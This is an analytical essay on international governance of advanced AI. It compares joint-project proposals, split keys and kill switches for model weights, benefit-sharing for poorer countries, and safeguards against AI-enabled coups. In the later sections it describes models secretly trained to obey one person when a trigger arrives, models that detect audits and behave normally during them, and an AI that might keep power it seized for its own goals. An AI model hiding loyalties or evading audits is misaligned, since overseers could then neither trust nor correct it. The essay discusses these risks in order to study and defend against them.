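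Intelsat shows that a country with a large technological lead may choose to share control. The United States could have built the network without its allies' technology, but it wanted their goodwill, and it needed other countries to provide ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. It also expected its lead to shrink, so it traded later influence for control of the early decisions. Forethought points out that the US government might refuse a similar trade for AI if it expected its lead to grow.

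Even a government that accepted the trade might not honour it. In 1969 American officials could not use a communications satellite to avoid renegotiating. But if American officials controlled a superintelligence during an interim period, they might not need anyone else's consent by the end of it. The initial terms therefore matter much more for AI than they did for satellites.

### Four plans for AI

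Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single project with a worldwide monopoly on the most advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model. Belfield describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and AI companies. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave AI to companies but encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them.

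| | Monopoly | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | Open investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Every willing state, perhaps led by the US and China | Nine founders, including the US; others can buy in | The US, allied democracies and companies | Investors anywhere, including governments |
| Who decides | Not specified | The US has 52% of votes; major decisions take two-thirds | The US, after consulting its allies | Shareholders, under the host country's laws |
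| Where the AI runs | One neutral site, or a few laboratories | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | In the US | In the host country and partly abroad |
| Other advanced AI projects | Banned | Members need permission for the largest training runs | Gradually merged into the partnership | Allowed in one version, suppressed in another |

Hausenloy and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations everywhere except at the joint project. Its scientists would begin with narrow systems, such as ones for medical research, and build powerful general-purpose AI only once they could do so safely. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), promises the world "democratic oversight" of this work, but neither paper explains who would vote or how. This gap is serious because once engineers solved alignment, the scientists would be free to build a superintelligence, and someone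 would have to give it orders.

Forethought's proposal is much more specific. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Another 10% would belong to all countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Because votes follow ownership, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

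The 23% of shares for sale could weaken this safeguard, because companies may buy shares but can't vote. If companies bought all of them and the project counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. The proposal's requirement that six of the nine founders agree would still restrain the United States, but the attached draft treaty leaves it out, so the founders would need to put it back.

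In Belfield's proposal, US allies would probably have no votes, because he doubts that the US government would risk being outvoted. They could complain or leave. Leaving is a real threat while the project is being built, since the United States depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. But the threat would be much weaker once the United States owned enough chips to finish the project, which is also when the allies would most need protection.

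Bostrom relies on property law, which is older and better tested than any new AI agency. If rich and powerful people in many countries owned shares in the company, they would have a personal reason to oppose a government that tried to seize it. Ownership would be very unequal, but he argues that it would be even more unequal under an American state project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. For an American state project, it would be 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none.

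Those figures describe who owns shares, but voting power can be far more concentrated. Bostrom mentions, purely as an illustration, giving some shares 1,000 votes each. If a company had 1,000 of these and 999,000 ordinary shares, the owners of the special shares would have 0.1% of the company and just over half of the votes. Bostrom would like voting power to be widely spread, but founders usually want to keep control.

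His plan also does little to stop a company from capturing its government. The investors who would protect the company from seizure would also have a reason to protect it from regulation, and some of them would sit in parliament.

### Splitting the key

Votes matter only if the losing side can't use the AI anyway. Forethought therefore suggests encrypting the model weights and dividing the key so that unlocking them takes two-thirds of the founders. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key like this.

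Suppose five countries want any three of them to be able to unlock the weights. The key is a secret number, say 20, though a real one would have dozens of digits. A computer picks two more numbers at random, say 5 and 3, and uses all three to make a polynomial:

f(x) = 20 + 5x + 3x²

The key is f(0). Each country gets a different point on the curve:

| Country | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
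| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| f(x) | 28 | 42 | 62 | 88 | 120 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three countries can calculate its value at zero. For A, B and C, the calculation is 3 × 28 − 3 × 42 + 62 = 20. Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer.

Two countries can't work out the key. A and B can calculate that 3 × 28 − 3 × 42 = −42, so they know the key is 42 less than C's number. But they don't know C's number, and for every possible key there is a different curve that passes through their two points. Real systems use only the remainders after division by a very large prime number, so every key remains equally likely even when two countries combine their numbers.

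This protects the weights only while they are locked. To run the model at a useful speed, the countries have to unlock the weights and load them into chips' memory. If those chips are in Virginia, American officials could copy the weights, and the other countries couldn't lock that copy by withdrawing their pieces of the key.

A kill switch might help. Bostrom describes data centres that keep running only as long as they regularly receive signed messages from enough countries. If five countries send messages and the machines need at least three, any three countries can stop the machines by staying silent. The host country could respond by tampering with the chips or moving the weights to chips without a switch. Current security features cannot reliably stop a state from breaking into chips it holds, so the partners would also need to control the building.

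Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. But Singapore's police would be closer than any other country's to the world's most powerful AI, and a stronger country might invade. Forethought suggests spreading the data centres among the founding states instead. No country could then seize all the computing power, but each site with a complete copy of the model would be another place from which it could be stolen.

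The partners could also divide the model itself, keeping half in Europe and half in America, so that a government that seized one half would still have to rebuild the other. Data takes about 30 milliseconds to travel 6,000 km by cable, so a round trip between the halves would take at least 60 milliseconds. If each word needed one round trip, the model could produce up to about 17 words a second, which is fast enough for a conversation. Training a divided model would be much harder because the chips exchange far more data. Guards and engineers from several countries could also work at each site, with authority to wipe the machines if the host tried to take them. None of this would be foolproof, but it would do more than a split key alone to prevent a host from ignoring a vote.

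### Does one project concentrate power or disperse it?

The obvious objection to a joint project is that it would give a single organisation more power than anyone else. Forethought tentatively favours such a project, but this concentration of power is one of its main hesitations. If a small group took control of the only superintelligence, nobody else would have one to resist them with.

Supporters can reply that votes, vetoes and split keys divide this power among the members. As an invented example, suppose each of five countries has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of getting a government in the next decade that would abuse the AI. If one country owns the AI, the chance of abuse is 10%. If using the AI requires any three of the five to agree, the chance that at least three turn abusive is about 0.9%. If all five build their own AI, the chance that at least one turns abusive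 is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

On these numbers the joint project looks much safer, but the consequences of abuse differ. If one of five rivals abused its AI, it would face four others with comparable AI, while three abusers who controlled a monopoly would face no comparable rival. People will therefore prefer several projects if they think rivals could contain an abuser, and one if they think the first serious attack would be decisive.

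The 0.9% also depends on the members being independent of each other. If the strongest member can bully two others into voting with it, or if it hosts the machines and can seize them, the chance returns to 10%. Belfield's partnership has this weakness by design, since the United States would decide everything and keep the AI on its own soil. He still ranks the partnership as less prone to misuse than a purely American project, because there would be more public debate and allies could object. That seems right in peacetime, but these checks offer little protection against a president who no longer cares what the allies think.

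Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. This is a good argument about how members would treat each other, but it doesn't apply to outsiders, because nine rich countries could vote unanimously to use their AI to dictate terms to everyone else. The checks also might not protect the members' own citizens, if the founders let each government use the AI at home as it pleased.

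A monopoly would also give enormous influence to whoever trained the model. Forethought proposes hiring one or more companies to do this, and its draft treaty suggests that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. Engineers who could align AI could build it this way, but they could also secretly make it loyal to their own chief executive. Engineers from several member countries would have to monitor the training closely enough to detect this.

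Joint ownership doesn't require a monopoly. Solving alignment and control would remove most of the usual safety argument for one, which is that a developer with rivals close behind risks being overtaken if it stops to test a dangerous system. The danger of an arms race or a war between rival projects would remain. That might still justify a monopoly, but only if the members had real physical control over the AI as well as votes. Without that control, two or three jointly owned projects that could inspect each other seem safer, because a coup inside one would not give the plotters unchallenged power.

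### States outside the project

International projects sometimes shut countries out. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN (2023) announced that in 2024 it would end its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus, neither of which was a member. It would keep working with Russian and Belarusian scientists at institutions elsewhere. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival network, Intersputnik, which remained small. These countries lost access to research or customers, but a country outside a superintelligence project might lose its ability to defend itself.

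The AI plans would also put pressure on outsiders. Hausenloy and colleagues propose ending sales of advanced chips to countries that do not sign. Forethought's plan would cut off AI-related trade with countries that train forbidden models and offer benefits to those that refrain from training them. China could join Forethought's project and buy shares, but it would hold no piece of the key because it would not be a founder. Forethought assumes that the United States would refuse to accept China as one.

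Belfield considers a project shared by the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable. He expects a rival that could not win the race to accept American dominance, negotiate or make threats, perhaps of cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. He thinks China would have less to fear from an allied project than from a purely American one, because secretly persuading all the allies to join a surprise attack would be hard. But under his plan the United States would not need to persuade them. Chinese officials would be reassured only if the allies could stop the AI from running.

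Open investment would exclude fewer people. Bostrom suggests that China could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country, which would give it a vote and a share of the profits. He accepts that the United States might still restrict what the company sold abroad and China might build its own AI anyway. Dividends would probably not persuade a government that feared military defeat to stop its own programme.

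An alliance without China would therefore let the most dangerous race continue, with more countries on one side. ITER shows that the United States, China and Russia can share an expensive technology, but none of them expects to defeat the others with a fusion reactor. Most other countries have no AI programme to trade away and cannot threaten a data centre, so they would have to judge the project by what it offered them.

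## What would states without advanced AI gain by joining?

Most countries will never build a frontier model. A treaty that only banned them from building one would give them nothing, and they would still have to let inspectors into their data centres. Bengio thinks poorer countries would sign only if nobody used AI to dominate them and they got a share of its benefits.

A rich country could meet the second condition without the first. It could pay every Kenyan $1,000 a year and still have sole control of an AI that could shut down Kenya's power grid.

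### What can they bargain with?

A moral argument for sharing the benefits is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI, so everyone should get some of the gain. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that many international agreements are closer to deals. Its example is the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, under which countries let foreigners use their plants and microbes in return for a share of the proceeds. Belfield adds a selfish reason for rich countries to share, since people in a poor country could misuse AI in ways that harm a rich one.

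Indonesia once got a deal by withholding bird flu samples. In 2007 it stopped sending them to the World Health Organization's laboratories because foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, the organization's members agreed that companies using the samples would help pay for the laboratories and set aside some of their products for use in a pandemic.

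An AI agreement would need several things from countries without advanced AI, including access for inspectors to the places where people can rent chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that rent out computing. China and the United States had 49 regions with the kind of chips AI needs, and the rest of the world had 52. The two countries have about 90% of the computing power, but a treaty between them alone would leave about half of these regions without inspectors.

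Minerals give a few countries some influence. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and Chile mines almost a quarter of the copper, which data centres need for wiring. But AI uses only a small share of either metal. Chile could not withhold copper from data centres without also withholding it from carmakers and builders and losing much of its own income.

Poorer countries can also make an agreement more legitimate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If two governments wrote the rules and enforced them on everyone else, other countries would have little reason to report violations.

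The best bargaining chip for states without advanced AI is probably that any country could host a secret project. Suppose 100 countries could each host one, and each has an independent 2% chance of accepting. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.98^100, or about 13%. To raise that to 90%, each country's chance of accepting would have to fall to about 0.1%. An agreement therefore needs nearly every country to join, including those too small to matter in other ways.

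Rich countries might find it cheaper to threaten a potential haven with a ban on chip sales than to pay it, because a secret project needs chips. But smugglers get around such bans. Gomes mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $31,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, as many as the hidden site in the earlier example used for a large training run that could be completed in 58 days. Threats also give a government no reason to help inspectors look for the chips.

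### Access that the supplier can withdraw

Model access could serve as a reward for complying. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI and distribute it to countries that markets serve badly. More speculatively, the paper suggests offering membership to countries that agree to regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military use. A scheme of this kind might work as follows:

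1. A country accepts the rules, and inspectors confirm that it is following them.
2. Its hospitals, schools and companies get accounts on a model that runs on foreign servers. Alternatively, a licensed local company gets its own copy of the model and sells access to it.
3. If inspectors find a violation that the country does not correct, the supplier closes the accounts.

The inspectors might not work for the supplier. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that many overlapping institutions will govern AI, rather than a single agency. The supplier would then need to know which institution's findings it must act on. Otherwise, a country could lose access because a rival accused it.

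Suppose a foreign developer offers a government $300 million in advance to host an illegal data centre, and inspectors have a 60% chance of finding it. The government gains by refusing only if the access it would lose if caught is worth more than $500 million, since 0.6 × 500 = 300.

Access to an ordinary model may not be worth much to these states. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which was advanced in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that markets have already spread some consumer AI widely. A government will not give up much for something its citizens can get cheaply anyway. The reward for joining would therefore have to include models close to the frontier, which are also the most useful for cyberattacks or for making weapons.

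Accounts on foreign servers limit that danger, because the supplier can watch for misuse and cut off users. But this control also makes the recipients dependent. Brookings' *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies* warns of "vendor lock-in", in which Caribbean countries increasingly rely on foreign systems that do not reflect their priorities. Once a country's hospitals and tax office run on such a system, the supplier could demand a favourable vote at the United Nations as easily as an inspection.

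A local copy would give the country more independence, but it would do little to help enforce a treaty because the supplier could not take it back. People could also remove its safeguards, which cost less than 20 cents in an experiment that Gomes cites. Access that the supplier can withdraw helps with enforcement but makes the country dependent on the supplier. Recipients could reduce that dependence by using several suppliers and requiring an independent panel to approve any cut-off.

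### Regional pools and the Bridgetown summit

At the November summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres promoted his proposal for a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The summit's Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to use and manage AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors, which would give every country a basic level of computing power.

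Several countries might share one data centre, with a development bank or donors paying part of the cost. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends clear rules on who may use such a centre, priority for public-interest projects and independent review of applications. It also recommends open standards, so users can move their work elsewhere. That would help if the host country tried to cut off a neighbour during a border dispute. India is planning something similar on a national scale, with more than 38,000 processors as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026).

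A pool of 10,000 H100 chips would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, plus the building, the network and about 14 megawatts of electricity. A group of governments could afford this with some help, but they would have to replace the chips every few years, so a donor who paid only for the first set would leave them with an outdated data centre.

The pool could also be used to break the limits in a treaty. *Democratising AI* (2023) observes that restricting computing power can help prevent misuse, so providing more of it requires weighing the risks. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations, the ceiling in some of the proposed agreements, in about three days. Inspectors could reduce this risk by limiting the connections between groups of 128 chips. A single group could still train a model with 10^22 operations, which may be enough to adapt AI to a local language,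 in a little over two days, but it would need more than seven months to reach 10^24. One shared pool is also easier to inspect than fifty small data centres.

Such limits might not satisfy Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, who said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. But testing needs much less computing power than building a frontier model, and it is needed because models don't work equally well in all languages. The UN's scientific panel on AI found, in a brief published the day before the summit, that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

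Nobody has promised to pay for the pools. The Call to Action only urges others to invest, and neither allAfrica nor Xinhua reports an amount or a deadline. The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that 86 countries signed a declaration on sharing AI's benefits at the Delhi summit nine months earlier, but the declaration's initiatives were also voluntary.

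Rich countries have often delivered aid late, even when they promised a specific amount. In 2009 they promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020 to deal with climate change, but first reached that amount in 2022, largely through loans. COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. The ozone fund, which paid for particular factories to replace particular chemicals, did better. A computing pool could copy that approach and, like the fund, give donors and recipients an equal say.

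### China's offer

China made its own offer in September, when Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries at their New Delhi summit. He said China would also support cooperation on large language models and hold training courses.

This is an offer of technology transfer, which means giving others the tools and skills to make or adapt a technology themselves. If China releases a model's weights openly, a government that downloads them can keep using the model even if it later quarrels with Beijing. The training courses could matter just as much, because a country without engineers cannot do much with the weights.

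However, Xi's speech did not specify how much China would spend, which models it would share, or a deadline (Xinhua, *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*, 2026). China can also stop releasing new models, and *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is already considering restrictions. If it did stop, countries still using the old models would gradually fall behind.

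The speech names no conditions that recipients must accept. It also defends "noninterference in internal affairs", so China seems unlikely to ask how a government uses the AI on its own citizens. That would make the offer attractive to many governments, including some that want to track dissidents. If Western suppliers demanded stricter conditions, a government that disliked them could turn to China. Conditional access works best if the main suppliers agree on the conditions, which the United States and China have not done.

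China also wants more members for the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Russia, founded in July. Xi invited the BRICS countries to join. But the summit's joint declaration, released the day before he proposed the open-source community, did not mention his plans for AI. It included a more general call for cooperation on access to AI resources. Developing countries may prefer to take what they can get from both sides.

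### A claim on extraordinary profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large compared with the world economy. Companies might agree now because most expect never to reach that threshold. A company that has already reached it would have much more to lose by signing.

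The thresholds and rates in this example are invented. Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and a company makes a $3 trillion profit.

| Part of the profit | Share of world output | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $600 billion | Up to 0.5% | 0% | $0 |
| Next $1.8 trillion | 0.5% to 2% | 10% | $180 billion |
| Last $600 billion | Above 2% | 40% | $240 billion |

The company would pay $420 billion, or 14% of its profit. That is about twice what rich countries gave in official aid in 2024, and would come to about $50 for each person in the world, or $600 for each of the poorest 700 million. But a company with a profit of $500 billion would pay nothing, even though that is more than three times the $161 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco made in 2022, one of the largest annual profits in history.

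Companies could exploit the thresholds. If the $3 trillion company split into four equal parts, each would earn $750 billion and owe 10% of $150 billion, so together they would pay $60 billion instead of $420 billion. To prevent this, the contract would have to count companies with the same owners as one. A company could also keep its profits low by spending its income on more data centres, and a government's AI project might make no profit.

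The payments would also come due when the company was at its most powerful. A Delaware court can order an ordinary company to honour a contract, but it would have more trouble with a company that had captured the government, because the government's police enforce the court's orders. Taking a small share of revenue from the start would bring in less money at first, but it would show early whether the company paid.

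### Income and control

Windfall payments could make a big difference to people's lives. Brookings warns that AI could replace workers in the call centres on which Caribbean economies partly depend, and the payments could support those workers. But a country that relies on payments from abroad has another reason to obey whoever sends them.

| What a country gets | Who could take it away | Influence over the most advanced AI |
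|---|---|---|
| Accounts on a foreign model | The supplier, within minutes | None |
| A share in a regional pool | The host, or whoever supplies new chips | None |
| A copy of a model | Nobody, but it becomes outdated | None |
| Windfall payments | A company that refuses to pay | None |
| Votes on how others use AI | Members strong enough to ignore them | Some, if the losers cannot act alone |

Mottley said Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and that this must be a condition of the sale. The switch would help if a model in a Barbadian bank malfunctioned or hackers took control of it, but it would not stop a foreign government from using AI in its own data centres against Barbados.

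Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, cannot impose many conditions on an AI supplier by itself, but a group of countries that bought AI together could ask for more. President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security before entering a market. He said 18 heads of state and government had already signed the call.

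To protect themselves from domination, poorer countries need a say in what other countries do with their AI, but votes alone may not give them one. Under Forethought's plan for a joint project, the nine founders would have 67% of the votes, just enough to make major decisions, so they could deploy a superintelligence even if every other country voted against it. If those decisions also needed a majority of the countries outside the founding group, the 10% set aside for all countries that followed the rules would matter much more.

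The outsiders would also need a physical way to enforce a veto, such as holding part of the key to the model weights or having staff inside the data centres. Bengio's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* suggests a related measure, a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries under multilateral governance. If Brazil or Kenya hosted some of these laboratories, they could do more than object to a decision made in Virginia.

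Poorer countries would do well to ask for these powers early, even if it means accepting less money. Payments can start later, but a veto is of little use once someone else has AI powerful enough to let them ignore it. Governments would hold the veto, however, so a president could use it to protect his country from foreign domination and still use AI against his own citizens.

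## What would stop those who control AI from abusing it at home?

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out, and that he had not carried out the order. Within about three hours, 190 members got into the chamber, some by climbing a fence, and voted unanimously to end martial law, after which the soldiers withdrew.

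Yoon failed because he needed hundreds of people to act quickly, and many of them stalled. Foreign governments and inspectors played no part in stopping him. Treaties do little to stop someone from seizing power, a company from capturing its government or a government from oppressing its people. Protection against these abuses depends mostly on people inside the country who can say no.

### How AI could make a coup easier

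A coup plotter has needed soldiers to hold the streets, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the power on, and he risked arrest if he approached the wrong person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that obedient AI could remove this check. If AI did these jobs, he would need the help of far fewer people.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the commanders are replaced with 20 copies of one AI model that has a 90% chance of obeying, the copies will probably all obey or all refuse, because they have the same training. The coup's chance of success is then close to 90%.

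Real commanders do not decide independently either. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to work out which side will win and then join it. But a plotter still has to convince them that he is winning, and Yoon ran out of time to do that.

The simplest way to use AI for a coup is to make it openly loyal to one leader. A president could order that the army's drones and planning systems be put under his personal command, and justify this as a way to react faster. Once machines did most of the army's work, a general who objected would have few soldiers to help him resist.

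The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive, or a spy among the engineers, could train a model to behave normally until a chosen moment and then obey him. If the army bought that model, the generals would not know that he could control it. AI already helps to build its successors, so the model might pass its secret loyalty on to the next one.

A few people could also keep the best AI to themselves. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a model that nobody outside the company has seen, each as good as a skilled hacker, strategist or speechwriter. The chief executive would have a secret staff larger than that of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which employed about 91,000 people in 1989.

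The argument is weaker for now because armies change slowly, and as long as people do most of the fighting, they can still refuse. The argument also depends on how many groups have comparable AI, since a plotter is much weaker if the courts, the opposition and rival companies have systems as good as his.

Democracies today fall more often to elected leaders than to soldiers. These leaders take over the courts, the election commission and the broadcasters one at a time, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela. AI could help with that too, but the leader would still have to win elections for some years, and his opponents would have time to notice.

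One reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter has to trust his AI, because he can't easily use people to check it while it is seizing power for him. An AI with its own goals might then keep that power for itself. This risk ought to frighten would-be dictators now, and it is one of the better reasons for them not to attempt a coup. Solving alignment would remove it.

### Losing power without a coup

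*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary people could lose their power without anyone plotting to take it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument: the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want as AI takes over more of the work, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

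Employers treat workers tolerably partly because they need their labour, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. In 2024 about five-sixths of US federal revenue came from taxes on individuals' incomes and on payrolls. If companies replaced most workers with AI, the treasury would have to get its money from those companies instead. In a crisis, a finance minister would then worry more about a dozen chief executives than about a general strike. The companies could use their influence to get laws that favoured more automation, and AI-made news and entertainment might persuade people to accept it.

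Repression would also become cheaper. The Stasi needed about one employee for every 180 East Germans. Suppose a country has 50 million people who each send 100 messages a day, at 40 tokens per message (tokens are the pieces of words that language models process). That is 200 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, a security ministry could have a model read every message for $20,000 a day, or about $7 million a year.

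Oil states offer some evidence about what happens when governments don't need their citizens' taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries rich in oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and in 2011 reported no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so institutions that are already strong can probably survive when citizens lose economic leverage. But Norway is only a partial test, because most people there still have to work.

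Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* ask why people would let themselves lose power if their AI did what they wanted. A voter could ask her assistant which bills would weaken her, and shareholders could tell companies to stop disempowering people. The usual reply is that knowing about a problem doesn't help much when acting on it puts people at a competitive disadvantage. For example, a firm that keeps its human staff may lose to one that replaces them with AI.

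Pensioners are a better example for the critics, because they no longer work or fight, yet governments spend enormous sums on them because they vote. This is encouraging, but it means that citizens would have to rely almost entirely on elections for the influence over government that they once also got from strikes, taxes and conscription.

The argument about gradual disempowerment also changes if AI is controllable. Somebody still gives the orders, so most people have lost power to a few, but humanity as a whole has not lost it. Chin and colleagues make the related point that control is relative, since one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. Gradual disempowerment is then a slow route to company capture and oppression, so measures against those abuses should help with it too.

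### Making refusal possible again

If AI replaces the people who could refuse illegal orders, engineers could build AI that refuses such orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that AI agents should obey the law even when their operators tell them to break it. The uniform behaviour of copies would then be an advantage, because a plotter refused by one copy could not find a more willing one.

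The weak point is that the AI would have to decide what the law is. In 2002 US Justice Department lawyers told the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard prisoners, and an AI that deferred to the government's lawyers would have helped the CIA do it. If an AI in Seoul had been ordered to jam the Assembly's phones, it would have had minutes to decide whether Yoon's decree was valid. In cases like Seoul's, a narrower rule might work better, under which the AI refuses any order that would stop a legislature, court or election from functioning and leaves the question of legality for later. Such a rule would do little against legal abuses. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data, including data on Americans, without warrants.

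Someone who controls the training could also add a secret exception. Independent auditors would look for such exceptions, but a model might detect the audit and behave normally during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that similarly detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Regulators missed this for years, until researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

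In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. Auditors therefore need this deeper access. Even with it, failing to find a hidden loyalty doesn't prove there is none, and a skilled conspirator would hide one better than researchers setting an exercise.

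Companies can also publish the rules their models follow, so that outsiders can notice when a model breaks them. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Its maker, xAI, said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and then began publishing those instructions. But published rules may not cover the models that matter most. Anthropic's constitution for Claude applies to its mainline models but not to some specialised ones, and an army's version could follow rules that no outsider has read.

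Publishing the rules also doesn't give anyone else a say in them. Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that a few private firms are setting the terms of American public life, and that the people affected have "no exit and no voice".

The Grok incident also suggests that no one person should be able to change a widely used model alone. Changes to its instructions, any retraining, and its largest or most dangerous uses could require approval from several parties, perhaps with split keys like those proposed for joint projects. But approval can become a formality. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret US court that authorises surveillance for foreign intelligence rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 requests. Its defenders say the government withdrew or corrected weak requests before the court ruled on them. Still, the judges normally heard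 only the government's side, so an approval panel for AI should include someone whose job is to argue against the request.

Legislators, judges and opposition parties could get their own access to advanced AI. They might use it to find an illegal clause in a 3,000-page budget or to check a ministry's claims. But at the rates of progress the UN panel cites, a court that received each model a year late would have one that could handle tasks only a third to an eighth as long as the newest model could. All of them should also use more than one supplier, because otherwise a concealed loyalty in one supplier's models could affect both the president and everyone meant to check on him.

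Outsiders on a company's board could restrain its chief executive. OpenAI's non-profit board tried this in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic has a trust whose members own no shares and can choose directors, but the company said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. When Volkswagen was cheating on emissions tests, workers' representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board and the state of Lower Saxony held two, but these members had jobs and dividends to protect.

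Whistleblowers are the last resort if a board fails. A 2025 California law protects employees of frontier developers who report certain catastrophic risks, which it defines mainly by deaths and damage to property. An engineer who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive might not know whether the law would protect them if they reported it. A broader law would help, although fewer people will be able to report anything as AI takes over the research.

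| Remedy | Against a seizure of power | Against company capture | Against oppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Strong, unless the plotter can retrain it | Some | Weak where the abuse is legal |
| Audits for concealed loyalties | Strong, with full access | Strong, with full access | Little |
| Published rules | Some | Some | Some, if they cover government models |
| Approval by several parties | Strong, if they are independent | Weak once officials depend on the company | Some |
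| Access for legislatures, courts and opposition | Strong, if it comes early | Some | Some |
| Outsiders on boards | Useful against a rogue chief executive | Weak | Little |
| Whistleblower protection | Some, while many people are involved | Some | Some |

The gaps are largest for oppression, because most of these measures guard against unauthorized use of AI, and an oppressive government can authorize its own use. Judges and voters have to stop it, and to do that they need to know what it is doing.

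### Dividing the power itself

In *Bounding Power*, Deudney draws on the republican tradition, as Sparrow does, to make a more general argument for dividing power. He argues that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy, where nobody can restrain anybody, and hierarchy, where nobody can restrain whoever is at the top. Applied to AI, his argument counts against giving everyone an unrestricted superintelligence and against giving the only one to a president. It supports dividing the power among several institutions that would need each other's agreement to use it.

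*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that democracy depends on a balance in which no single bad actor can do too much damage, and that superintelligence ends this balance even if it is aligned and a democracy builds it. If the head of a military programme that trained the first superintelligence decided to use it to seize power, a court could rule against him, but nobody could enforce the ruling.

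That is a good objection to dividing power only on paper, but it is weaker if other institutions physically control some of the chips, the staff or the keys, so that the programme's head can't run the system alone. *By Strong Default* also considers laws that would make training public and require developers to teach the system to value democracy. Its author doubts that anyone knows how to write or enforce such laws, but thinks oversight may be possible during training, when the people in charge may not yet have enough power to prevent it.

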